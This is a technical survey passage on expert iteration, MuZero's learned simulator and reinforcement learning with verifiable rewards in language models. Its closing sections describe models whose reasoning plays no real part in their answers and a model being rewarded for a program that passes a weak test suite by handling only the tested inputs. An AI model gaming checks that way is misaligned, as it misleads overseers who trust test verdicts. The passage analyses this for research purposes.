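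The network also looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. The classifier recovered the later move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% in solved puzzles. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play, and tested this by adjusting the network's internal state to give less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it failed 129 puzzles that it had solved before.

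They also ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles. It gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the training target would have favoured that move. Such positions probably never came up in self-play, and the network carried over a habit of safe play from the positions that did. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose, so a search could use these estimates to correct the choice. Given enough simulations, the full engine did find the forgotten moves. These causal tests cover one network, and puzzles favour sacrifices far more than ordinary games do.

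### Search distillation for language models

Language models have no built-in move list or value estimate, so a search record must be converted to text before they can learn from it. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained separate game-playing networks by self-play on four small board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. The game network ran 50 simulations in each selected position. A program then wrote out the preferred move, a plausible alternative and, where available, the opponent's reply, and checked every line by replaying it in the game's own code. The corpus has at most 5,000 examples per game, and a fifth of them are questions about the board, such as which moves are legal.

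The researchers trained language models on this text in two ways. In the first, the model learned to reproduce the written explanations. In the second, the model wrote its own answer and learned from the token probabilities of a frozen copy that could see the explanation. As a control, they repeated the second method with moves from a simple rule-based player that does no search. The table gives the mean score on six mathematics benchmarks and the win rate on 15 unfamiliar board games for the second method and its control. Qwen3 is Alibaba's model family and Llama is Meta's.

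| Model | Maths: before / rule-based / search | Wins (%): before / rule-based / search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 / 33.9 / 36.6 | 15 / 35 / 45 |
| Qwen3-8B, no long reasoning | 48.3 / 51.0 / 51.4 | 45 / 45 / 55 |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning | 74.9 / 74.9 / 75.0 | 53.7 / 55.8 / 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 / 19.3 / 19.2 | 45 / 50 / 50 |

The headline gain in mathematics, from 24.1 to 36.6, came from the smallest Qwen model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The rule-based control produced 9.8 of those 12.5 points, so most of the gain came from practice on rule-checked game problems and only 2.7 points from the search. The other models gained little or nothing in mathematics. Search helped more consistently in the games, where it beat the control for all three Qwen setups. However, most of the win rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests that each was measured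 over few games. Training a model to reproduce the written explanations could do real harm. It cut the share of legal moves made by Qwen3-8B with long reasoning from 100% to 30.6%.

This procedure is distillation without the loop of expert iteration. The language model never guides the search, and the game networks don't improve as it learns. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards comes closer to a loop, as Sandmann and colleagues point out, because the model learns from its own successful attempts. Molfetta and colleagues tested their language models only without search, so they didn't measure a component gap, but they compared the models' moves with a fresh 50-simulation search of the same positions. The trained model won more often where its moves agreed with the search. This is consistent with the model having learned some of the search's preferences, but it doesn't show that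 the model compares moves in the same way.

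## From AlphaGo to MuZero: which rules and simulators the network learned

Expert iteration trains a network to imitate a search, but the search relies on parts outside the network. It needs the rules to work out where a move leads, and DeepMind's first Go program, AlphaGo, also needed human games to learn from and fast playouts to help judge a position. Between 2016 and 2019, DeepMind published four programs that used fewer and fewer of these parts.

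| Outside part | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Hand-made input features | Kept, a small number | Dropped | Dropped, but with some rule-based inputs | As in AlphaZero |
| Playouts to the end of the game | Kept, alongside a value network | Learned, as a value estimate | Learned | Learned |
| Rules inside the search | Kept | Kept | Kept | Learned, except the legal moves in the current position |
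| Rules in the training environment | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

### From playouts to a value network

In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), AlphaGo's policy network first trained on human expert moves and then improved through self-play. A second, faster network, also trained on expert moves, played simulated games from positions in the search. A value network estimated who would win.

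The rules can score the final position of a playout exactly, but both sides play weakly to get there. Suppose White has 60 legal replies and only one of them wins. A playout that moves at random finds that reply about once in 60 tries, so the average result makes the position look lost for White. A value network trained on strong games can learn to recognize the position as a win, although nothing checks its estimate at that moment. AlphaGo's playouts were better than random but still sacrificed move quality for speed.

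AlphaGo Zero stopped using playouts. According to DeepMind, it also merged the policy and value networks into one and took only the black and white stones as input. The exact scoring rule still decided the winner of every training game, so the network learned to estimate value from the same rule that scored playouts, but on much better games.

Silver and colleagues list all the game knowledge built into AlphaZero. The search used the rules to generate new positions, detect and score finished games, and set the probability of illegal moves to zero. The rules also shaped the network's inputs, such as castling rights and the number of times a position had occurred, and its outputs, which in chess cover 4,672 possible moves. The typical number of legal moves set the amount of exploration noise. AlphaGo Zero had turned each Go position into eight by rotation and reflection, but AlphaZero dropped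 this technique because the rules of chess and shogi aren't symmetric.

AlphaZero used a separate network for each game, and Aske Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The training method carries over to a new game, but someone has to supply the new rules.

### MuZero's three functions

MuZero replaced the rules inside the search with a learned simulator. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three functions that share one set of training updates:

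- The representation function h turns the observations so far, such as the recent board positions, into a hidden state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ). A hidden state is a large array of numbers with no prescribed meaning.
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible move and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function f reads a policy and a value from a hidden state: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

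During a search, h runs once on the real position. Each simulation then follows the tree to an unexplored move and calls g to create the new state and f to evaluate it. The search is otherwise close to AlphaZero's, so searching with the learned simulator takes about as many network calls as AlphaZero needed for evaluation alone.

Training unrolls the same functions along games that MuZero has already played. Suppose the training program picks the position after move 30 of a stored Go game. The representation function h encodes it as s⁰. The program then feeds moves 31 to 35 from that game into g one at a time, and g produces s¹ to s⁵. From each of these six hidden states, f predicts a policy and a value. For s², which corresponds to the position after move 32, the policy target is the share of search visits that each move received in the real position, and the value target is the final result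 of the game. The error at s⁵ passes back through all five applications of g and into h, so each update adjusts all three functions.

The full loss over K steps, with K set to 5, is

l = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs from k = 0 to K, u is the reward that the environment gave, z is the value target, and π is the search's policy. In board games the only reward comes at the end, so Schrittwieser and colleagues leave out the reward term. What remains is AlphaZero's loss, applied at six points along a sequence of moves instead of one. In Atari video games, where points arrive throughout, z adds up ten steps of real rewards and the search's own estimate of what follows.

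No term in this loss compares a hidden state with the board. If two positions differ only in stones that affect neither the best moves nor the winner, g may map them to the same state. Schrittwieser and colleagues left out such a term because a model that has to reconstruct every pixel of an Atari screen uses much of its capacity on details that don't matter for play.

### Where the true rules still enter

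AlphaZero's search consulted the rules for three things, and MuZero handles each of them differently:

1. To find the position after a move, AlphaZero ran a perfect simulator. MuZero applies g.
2. To find the available moves, AlphaZero removed illegal ones everywhere in the tree. MuZero removes them only at the root, which is the current real position.
3. When a simulated game ended, AlphaZero stopped and used the true result. MuZero has no special treatment for finished games and can keep searching past the end. Training treats a finished game as a state that no further move can change, so the network should go on predicting the same value.

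The paper's abstract describes MuZero as playing "without any knowledge of the game rules". That is true inside the search tree, but the network still gets information about the true rules from the environment that generates its games. The environment executes each chosen move, supplies the next position and the legal moves at the root, and decides when the game is over. The final result of −1, 0 or +1 is also determined exactly by the rules.

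Restricting the search to legal moves at the root also explains how MuZero can do without that restriction deeper in the tree. An illegal move at the root gets no visits, so its policy target is zero whenever it is illegal. From these targets, which an exact checker has already filtered, the network quickly learns to give illegal moves almost no probability.

The encoding of positions and moves also contains some knowledge of the rules. For chess, MuZero represents a move by its starting square, target square and type of promotion, along with a marker for whether the target is on the board. It also receives the last 100 board positions, compared with 8 in Go and shogi, so that it can correctly predict draws, which may depend on repeated positions or a long run of moves without progress.

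With these supports, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, where it evaluated positions with a smaller network (16 processing blocks to AlphaZero's 20). Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that each application of g may add to the network's analysis of the position, so the hidden state may store that analysis along with a description of the board. If so, g isn't purely a simulator, because it does some of the evaluation that AlphaZero left to its value network.

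Schrittwieser and colleagues also varied the thinking time in Go. MuZero had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, yet at up to 10 seconds it still matched a search that used the perfect simulator. In Atari, the benefit of longer searches levelled off at around 100 simulations. Choosing moves from the policy alone also worked well there, which they take as a sign that the policy had internalized much of the benefit of search.

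### Accuracy away from the agent's own play

Strong play doesn't show that the learned simulator is accurate, because an accurate policy and value network could compensate for its mistakes. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested the simulator separately in *What model does MuZero learn?* They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments have exact simulators to compare the learned one against.

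For a policy π, a state s and a horizon of h steps, their measure is

error = | v(s) − v̂(s) |

where v(s) is the total reward that π would really collect over h steps, with later rewards discounted, and v̂(s) is the total that the learned model predicts for the same policy. A model is value-equivalent for a set of policies if its predictions are right for all of them. Being right for every deterministic policy would guarantee that unlimited planning in the model finds the best one.

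Even when MuZero's model evaluated the policy that had gathered its training data, its errors were close to zero only over short horizons and grew steadily towards the 5 or 10 steps for which it had trained. He and colleagues listed every possible sequence of actions of a fixed length, eight in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments, and ranked them by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three environments, the model's errors were larger for less likely sequences. They also used models saved early in training to evaluate the better policies that the same agents reached later. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and a search can't find a better policy if its model misjudges that policy.

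To see how this affects planning, they replaced the value network's estimates with random playouts inside the learned model, so that the search depended on that model. Without guidance from the policy network, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did much worse than the same search in the true simulator. With guidance, it beat the policy network by a limited amount in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and didn't beat it in Breakout.

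He et al. conclude that the policy network serves two purposes in MuZero. It saves time by directing the search to promising moves, as in AlphaZero, and it also keeps the search among moves for which the model is fairly accurate. They measured this directly in Cart Pole and found smaller errors along the paths of the guided search. They tested no board games, and their agents were far smaller than DeepMind's, so the sizes of these errors may not carry over to Go.

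### Errors over long simulations

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, on Gomoku, where the first player to place five stones in a row wins, and on the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. For each model, they also trained a decoder network to reconstruct the board or screen from the hidden state. This let them unroll g for several moves, decode the result and compare it with the true position.

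In the board games, the decoded positions were accurate for the first few unrolled steps and blurred by step 20. In Atari, errors appeared sooner and affected small moving objects most, such as the ball in Breakout. Positions from early in training, which the final agent would rarely reach, decoded worse in all five games, which agrees with He and colleagues' result for unlikely actions. However, training the decoder rewards the network for keeping the board recoverable from the hidden state, and ordinary MuZero's training does not, so a clear picture doesn't show that DeepMind's MuZero stored the board. Adding the decoder did not hurt play much. The Go model with a decoder rated 1,089 Elo, against 1,000 for the one without.

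Searches go deeper than the five steps of training. In Go and Gomoku, searches of 400 simulations averaged about 15 moves deep, and searches of more than 10,000 averaged about 30. Guei and colleagues explain that the extra depth doesn't ruin the result because the search averages many value estimates for each move, so errors can cancel. If four estimates are off by +0.2, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.2, their average is correct. In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 unrolled states gave much smaller errors than a single estimate. In Gomoku the error levelled off at about 0.2, and in Pong averaging made no significant difference.

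Averaging cancels errors only when they fall on both sides of the true value. If four estimates are all 0.1 too high, their average is also 0.1 too high, and more simulations won't change that. Guei and colleagues' mathematical argument therefore assumes that the average error shrinks as the search accumulates estimates. This assumption matches their measurements in Go but isn't guaranteed to hold in other games. Consistent with this, more simulations made the agents stronger in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, while performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman dropped once searches reached thousands of simulations.

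Both teams build on de Vries and colleagues (2021), who found that the hidden states g produces often drift away from those h produces for the same real position. Later versions of MuZero add a training term that pulls the two together. Guei and colleagues tested this term in Breakout, where it made the decoded screens much clearer but had no consistent effect on scores.

### What planning contributes

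A search that tolerates a flawed simulator may not depend on it much. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated three uses of MuZero's search: computing the policy targets for training, choosing moves in the games that supply training data, and choosing moves in the final test. They compared the variants on eight tasks, including 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, two Atari games and three simulated robots. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

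| Use of full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None; one step of look-ahead for training targets | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing moves during training only | 66.7% |
| Both uses during training | 90.3% |
| Both uses during training, and at test time | 100% |

Search during training accounts for most of the gain over one-step look-ahead. An agent that trained with search and then played without it kept about 90% of the full score, though search at test time still helped a lot in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed arm. Searching just two moves ahead during training gave reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban. An improved version of MuZero's planning also played Go strongly with as few as two or four simulations, according to a result that He and colleagues cite.

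Hamrick and colleagues then put the true simulator back into the search of trained agents without changing the weights, which measures the component gap for the simulator alone. Across the tasks tested, which did not include Go, planning with the true simulator improved the median score by only about 2 percentage points over the ordinary agent. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled at 625 simulations, but there the simulator also gave the agent information hidden from the player, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

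He and colleagues found a much larger advantage for the true simulator in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Their tasks were different, and they removed the value network from the search, whereas Hamrick and colleagues kept it. The true simulator's advantage is therefore small when the search can use the policy and value networks, and larger when it has to depend on simulated rewards.

A search that uses the true rules can still be misled by errors in the networks that guide it. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with one that tries every move in turn, performance collapsed, even with the true simulator. They attribute this to the value network's unreliable estimates for positions that follow moves the agent would rarely make. Opponents have exploited similar blind spots to beat strong Go programs that search with exact rules.

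### A working simulator and a copy of the rules

The rules of a game give the next position, the legal moves and the result for any position and any move, but MuZero is trained only to predict the policy, value and reward along sequences it played itself. These experiments are consistent with a simulator that is good enough for the agent's own play and gets worse as play departs from it.

Guei and colleagues decoded a MuZero search in Gomoku whose tree included a move onto an occupied point and another in which White completed five in a row after Black had already won. AlphaZero's search would have excluded both moves, but MuZero's model allowed them and returned blurred positions. The illegal win for White did not harm the search because the value still favoured Black. More generally, the values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game, which was long enough for the search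 to work adequately.

The same model would be unsound as a verifier, because it processes illegal moves much as it does legal ones and has no output for rejecting a move. Adding such an output wouldn't be enough, because a verifier has to be reliable on wrong proposals, and MuZero's training games contain no illegal moves and few bad ones. A beginner's game would be full of positions that are rare in the training data.

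Changing the rules would expose the same limitation. If a programmer edited AlphaZero's simulator to forbid a certain move, the next search would exclude it, though the policy and value networks would still be tuned to the old game. MuZero would stop making the move itself, because the environment would remove it at the root of the search, but the search would still include it among the opponent's possible moves until new training games corrected the model.

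Even a perfect simulator gives an agent limited help in unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pacman, and tested them on mazes of a different type. With the learned model, more search raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, then lowered them sharply. With the true simulator, the gains were larger and the decline didn't begin until 3,125 simulations, but scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained directly on the new mazes. Exact predictions of each step did not make up for a policy and value network that had not learned to judge such mazes.

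## Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: what a verdict changes

MuZero trains on several targets for every position it replays. In RLVR, a language model may write several thousand tokens and receive one number for all of them, usually 1 if the verifier accepts the final answer and 0 if it doesn't. This reward doesn't include the verifier's code, its intermediate results or any reasons for its verdict. Such sparse feedback can still raise scores a great deal, and researchers disagree about what the model learns from it.

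### From STaR to GRPO

The simplest way to train on verdicts is to keep the attempts that passed and have the model imitate them. *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, did this for questions that came with answers but no worked solutions. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes the loop:

1. The model writes out reasoning and an answer for each question.
2. A program compares each answer with the known one and discards the reasoning that led to wrong answers.
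3. The model trains on the rest by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it.
4. The updated model tries the questions again.

The loop resembles expert iteration, with a filter in place of the search. A search can find good moves that the network underrates, but a filter can only keep attempts the model has already written. It discards wrong attempts, so they have no effect on the weights.

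Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, learns from wrong attempts too. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt should score, and rewards the model for beating the estimate. GRPO drops that network and compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem:

1. The current model writes a group of G attempts at one problem.
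2. The verifier gives each attempt i a reward rᵢ of 0 or 1.
3. The training program computes each attempt's advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, over the group.
4. The update raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one.

Clipping and a penalty keep the update steps small. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The token contributes min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) to the objective, where the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The standard version also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference copy of the model.

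### One group of eight attempts

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the puzzle 3, 3, 8, 8, and two of them reach 24. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

With ε = 0.2, if a token had probability 0.30 in a correct attempt, raising its probability above 0.36 no longer improves the training objective. If the attempt was wrong, lowering the probability below 0.24 brings no further improvement.

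The same verdict has a different weight in a different group:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A rare success therefore counts for more than a routine one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers often run GRPO with many attempts per problem because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other attempts at the same problem.

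Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the update makes a useless detour in a correct attempt more likely and a good opening step in a wrong attempt less likely. These errors average out only over many groups, because a good step appears more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones.

The model learns nothing from a group in which all attempts pass or all fail. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain only failures. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, measured how often such groups occurred when they trained a model on the number puzzle CountDown with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards them. DAPO discarded 60.7% of the groups. The gains were also concentrated on problems that the model could already solve sometimes. On 1,024 new puzzles, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 35.8% to 66.0%, while the share of puzzles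 solved at least once in 16 attempts rose only from 73.7% to 76.6%. The model could call a calculator both before and after this training.

### How much of the verifier a verdict carries

If an attempt passes with probability p, its verdict carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

For p = 0.25 this is 0.81 bits, so the eight verdicts above carry at most 6.5 bits in total. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most 1 bit, at a pass rate of 50%, and only 0.08 bits at a pass rate of 1%. This limit doesn't depend on how much work the verifier does. Lean may check ten thousand steps of a proof, but a reward of 0 or 1 doesn't identify the step that failed. The plan validator VAL's messages to GPT-4, in contrast, named the step and the unmet condition.

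One training run shows how little information the verdicts contain. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 competition-style mathematics problems, using 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each. After 450 steps the model had received 460,800 verdicts, which contain at most 58 kilobytes of information, about as much as 10,000 words of plain text. That is enough to record the answers to all 2,000 problems but far too little to teach mathematics from nothing. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 9.9% to 42.5% on the training problems and from 10.2% to 28.3% on unseen ones. The larger gain on the training problems suggests some memorization, and the gain on unseen problems must draw heavily on pretraining.

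When the verifier is an answer key, it has no checking procedure for the network to learn. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward in such a setup as 1 if the attempt's answer is equivalent to the stored answer, and 0 otherwise. For a problem whose answer is 73, the verifier contains only that number, not a way to reach or test it. A model trained this way may still learn to check its work, since that could earn more reward, but it has to develop the procedure itself.

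Some verifiers do contain a procedure. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 418 small puzzle environments in code, each with a problem generator and a checker. In one of them, the checker computes the lowest total for a route through a grid of numbers and compares it with the answer from the model being trained. That model receives only a reward of 0 or 1, as it would with an answer key.

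He et al. found that checkers written in code still made a difference. On Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks, training with the code checkers improved the starting model's score by 14%, from 65.9 to 75.2. Training on reference solutions written by a language model, without code, improved it by 4%. The reward has the same form in both cases, so the code checkers probably did better because they gave the right verdict more often.

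### The case for reweighting

If verdicts carry so little, training may only make the model more likely to write solutions that it could already produce. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts passes the verifier. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 comes closer to measuring what the model can produce at all. In the run described above, the two moved in opposite directions on the 821 unseen problems:

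| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues found this crossing in every model family they tried, in mathematics, programming and visual problems. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-weight base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 19 of the 20 that its trained version solved. Six reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO, gave similar results.

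They also found that the base model assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, but they tested only two problems, so this adds little to the pass@k results. By contrast, a model distilled on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored above its base model at every k. A written solution supplies a target for each of its tokens, so it can teach steps that the student would rarely generate itself.

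AlphaGo Zero also learned from verdicts, since its only external judgment was who won, but it had no such ceiling. Yue and colleagues attribute the difference to the space of possible outputs. Go has at most a few hundred moves per turn, so a program can start from random play and explore. Random text is almost never a correct solution, so a language model needs its pretrained habits to get any reward, and those habits then limit what it tries. AlphaGo Zero also used search, which GRPO lacks.

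A theorem seems to show that RLVR only reweights solutions the base model can already write. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) states it as supp(π) ⊆ supp(q), where q is the base model, π is the trained model, and the support is the set of texts with a probability above zero. If the base model can't write a solution, RLVR can never reward it. The paper contrasts this theorem with its own proof that calling external programs does enlarge what a model can reach.

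They credit the theorem to *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which also explains why it excludes so little. A language model computes its probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so every finite text is in the support of every such model, trained or not. In practice, a solution has to be likely enough to appear among the attempts sampled. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight will include a success 0.8% of the time, 256 attempts 23% of the time, and 4,096 attempts 98% of the time.

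Wu and colleagues therefore counted the problems each model solved only before training and those it solved only after. They made up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and somewhat fewer at most others. RLVR made models much more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. On a hard set of graph colouring problems, one trained model was right 96% of the time on a single attempt, against 12% for its base model, yet both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. In all eight comparisons of a trained model with its starting point, the model solved more problems only before training than only after.

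Supervised fine-tuning did better on this measure. Wu and colleagues compared the two methods using the same starting model and problem set. Fine-tuning gained at least as many problems as it lost on all six mathematics benchmarks, whereas DAPO had a net loss on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% with a single attempt, against 36.0% for fine-tuning. With 256 attempts, DAPO scored 55.2%, against 66.9% for fine-tuning and 63.2% for the base model.

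Wu and colleagues also cite a 2025 report by Shao, Li and colleagues that RLVR can help even when rewards are noisy or spurious. This challenges the view that the new skill comes from the verifier. A random reward carries no information about correctness, so any gain from it must come from the update rule acting on what the model can already do. This doesn't show that accurate verdicts are useless.

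Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared which attention heads were active in solving mathematics problems before and after each kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation added many heads that stayed active. GRPO added few, and it kept adding and dropping them as the reward went up and down. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mostly makes better use of existing pathways. This fits the reweighting view, but most of their evidence on GRPO comes from one model with 1.5 billion weights. The number of active heads is also an indirect measure of ability, because a small change in the right place could have a large effect.

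### The case for new ability

Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in 2025 that the pass@k curves cross only in domains where the base model has already had a lot of practice, such as mathematics. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model called ProRL for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks, with extra measures to keep its outputs diverse, and reported that its abilities expanded.

*The Invisible Leash*, which shares four authors with ProRL, is partly a reply to this work. It found that the later version of ProRL solved 48 problems that its base model never solved, and failed on 175 that the base model solved. Of the 48 new problems, 39 were outside mathematics, as expected from the domain argument. On three puzzle types, including one in which the model colours graphs with 20 points, an earlier version of ProRL kept its lead at every number of attempts tested.

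The raw counts make the losses look worse than they are, because the base model had already solved 2,563 of the 3,404 problems and left few to gain. The later ProRL gained 48 of a possible 841, or 5.7%, and lost 175 of a possible 2,563, or 6.8%. In mathematics alone, it gained 9 of 136 (6.6%) and lost 62 of 1,411 (4.4%). Some of these gains and losses will be due to chance, since a solution that turns up about once in 8,000 attempts may appear in one model's sample and not in the other's. By these figures, the set of problems the model could solve neither grew nor shrank very much.

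Pass@k can also overstate the base model's ability, because most mathematics verifiers check only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A base model's answers vary more than those of a trained model that keeps giving the same answer, so it has more chances to be right by luck. Wen and colleagues (2025) proposed counting a success only when the reasoning is also right, and according to Wu and colleagues, RLVR looks better on that measure.

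Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. The curves still crossed on the 18 AIME problems that remained after they removed those a model could occasionally answer without any working. They also read the successful solutions to the hardest problems, which the model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of six such problems, and the trained model for four. These numbers are small, but the curves also cross in programming, where guessing a program that passes all the tests is nearly impossible.

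Another argument is that training can give a model a new ability by making its existing skills more reliable. Suppose a solution needs five steps, and the model gets each of them right 20% of the time. It gets all five right about once in 3,125 attempts, so even 256 attempts have only an 8% chance of including a full solution. If practice on other problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 59% of the time. Strictly speaking, the base model could already produce the whole solution, but for anyone using the model, the ability is new. Wu and colleagues suggest that better coordination of partly reliable skills may explain ProRL's gains on tasks like graph colouring, though they haven't tested this.

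The same arithmetic suggests how a different training design might get further. If the model solves a problem once in 3,125 attempts, GRPO almost never has a success to learn from. If training on easier problems first raises that rate to 5%, about a third of the groups of eight attempts will contain at least one success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of the problems, can take a model beyond the capacity of its base model. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training could also do this. When they raised the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

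In the experiments that compared models problem by problem, most of the gain came from reweighting. Reweighting can close much of a component gap, but it only makes the model better at proposing. These results don't show that the model has learned to judge or to simulate the check.

### Right answers without the reasoning

The reward depends only on the answer, so a model can earn it even if its written reasoning plays no part in reaching that answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures to test whether the reasoning does play a part.

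The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning. Yu and colleagues cut the reasoning off after k of its T tokens, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability pₖ of the answer that it had originally given. Then

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ. If the model is already committed to its answer before it starts reasoning, CIR is close to zero.

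Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the reasoning with the answer deleted and predicted the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is the share of cases in which the two predictions agree. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass it with some steps missing.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles with automatic checkers. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. At the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. In a task about rearranging matrices, for example, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan that never worked out the intermediate matrices. Both measures increased reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

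Their explanation is that a model can solve many of these tasks without writing anything down. To check this, they trained the model to answer directly, with no reasoning. On the tasks where both measures were low at the end of training, direct answering did about as well or better. The experiment used small models and short puzzles, so it doesn't show that long reasoning doesn't help with hard mathematics, where a model is much less likely to reach the answer in one pass.

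Fine-tuning on a small set of good worked solutions before RLVR raised both measures. Adding CIR and SR to the reward also raised them, without loss of accuracy. Either change gives the model information about its reasoning that the verdict on the answer doesn't contain.

### Learning the verifier's mistakes

Training raises the probability of whatever the verifier accepts, which may differ from what is correct. Suppose four of eight attempts at a problem are correct, but the checker can parse only two of them because the other two use a different notation. The two parsed attempts get +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, so training discourages the two correct answers in the other notation as much as the four wrong ones.

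While testing ProRL on Reasoning Gym, Wu and colleagues found that several checkers rejected correct answers from the base model over details of format, such as extra spaces, a fraction in another notation, or a repeated factor written as a power. ProRL, whose training had included Reasoning Gym problems, generally wrote its answers in the form the checkers expected. Without a correction, this adaptation to the checkers would look like a gain in reasoning. Wu and colleagues therefore clarified the instructions and accepted more formats before comparing the two models. They note that their protocol differs as a result from the one used for ProRL's original scores.

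The adaptation was harmless here because the answers in the expected format were still correct. An unsound checker is more dangerous. If one program in a group passes a weak test suite by handling only the tested inputs, and the genuine attempts to solve the problem all fail, the wrong program gets an advantage of +2.65.

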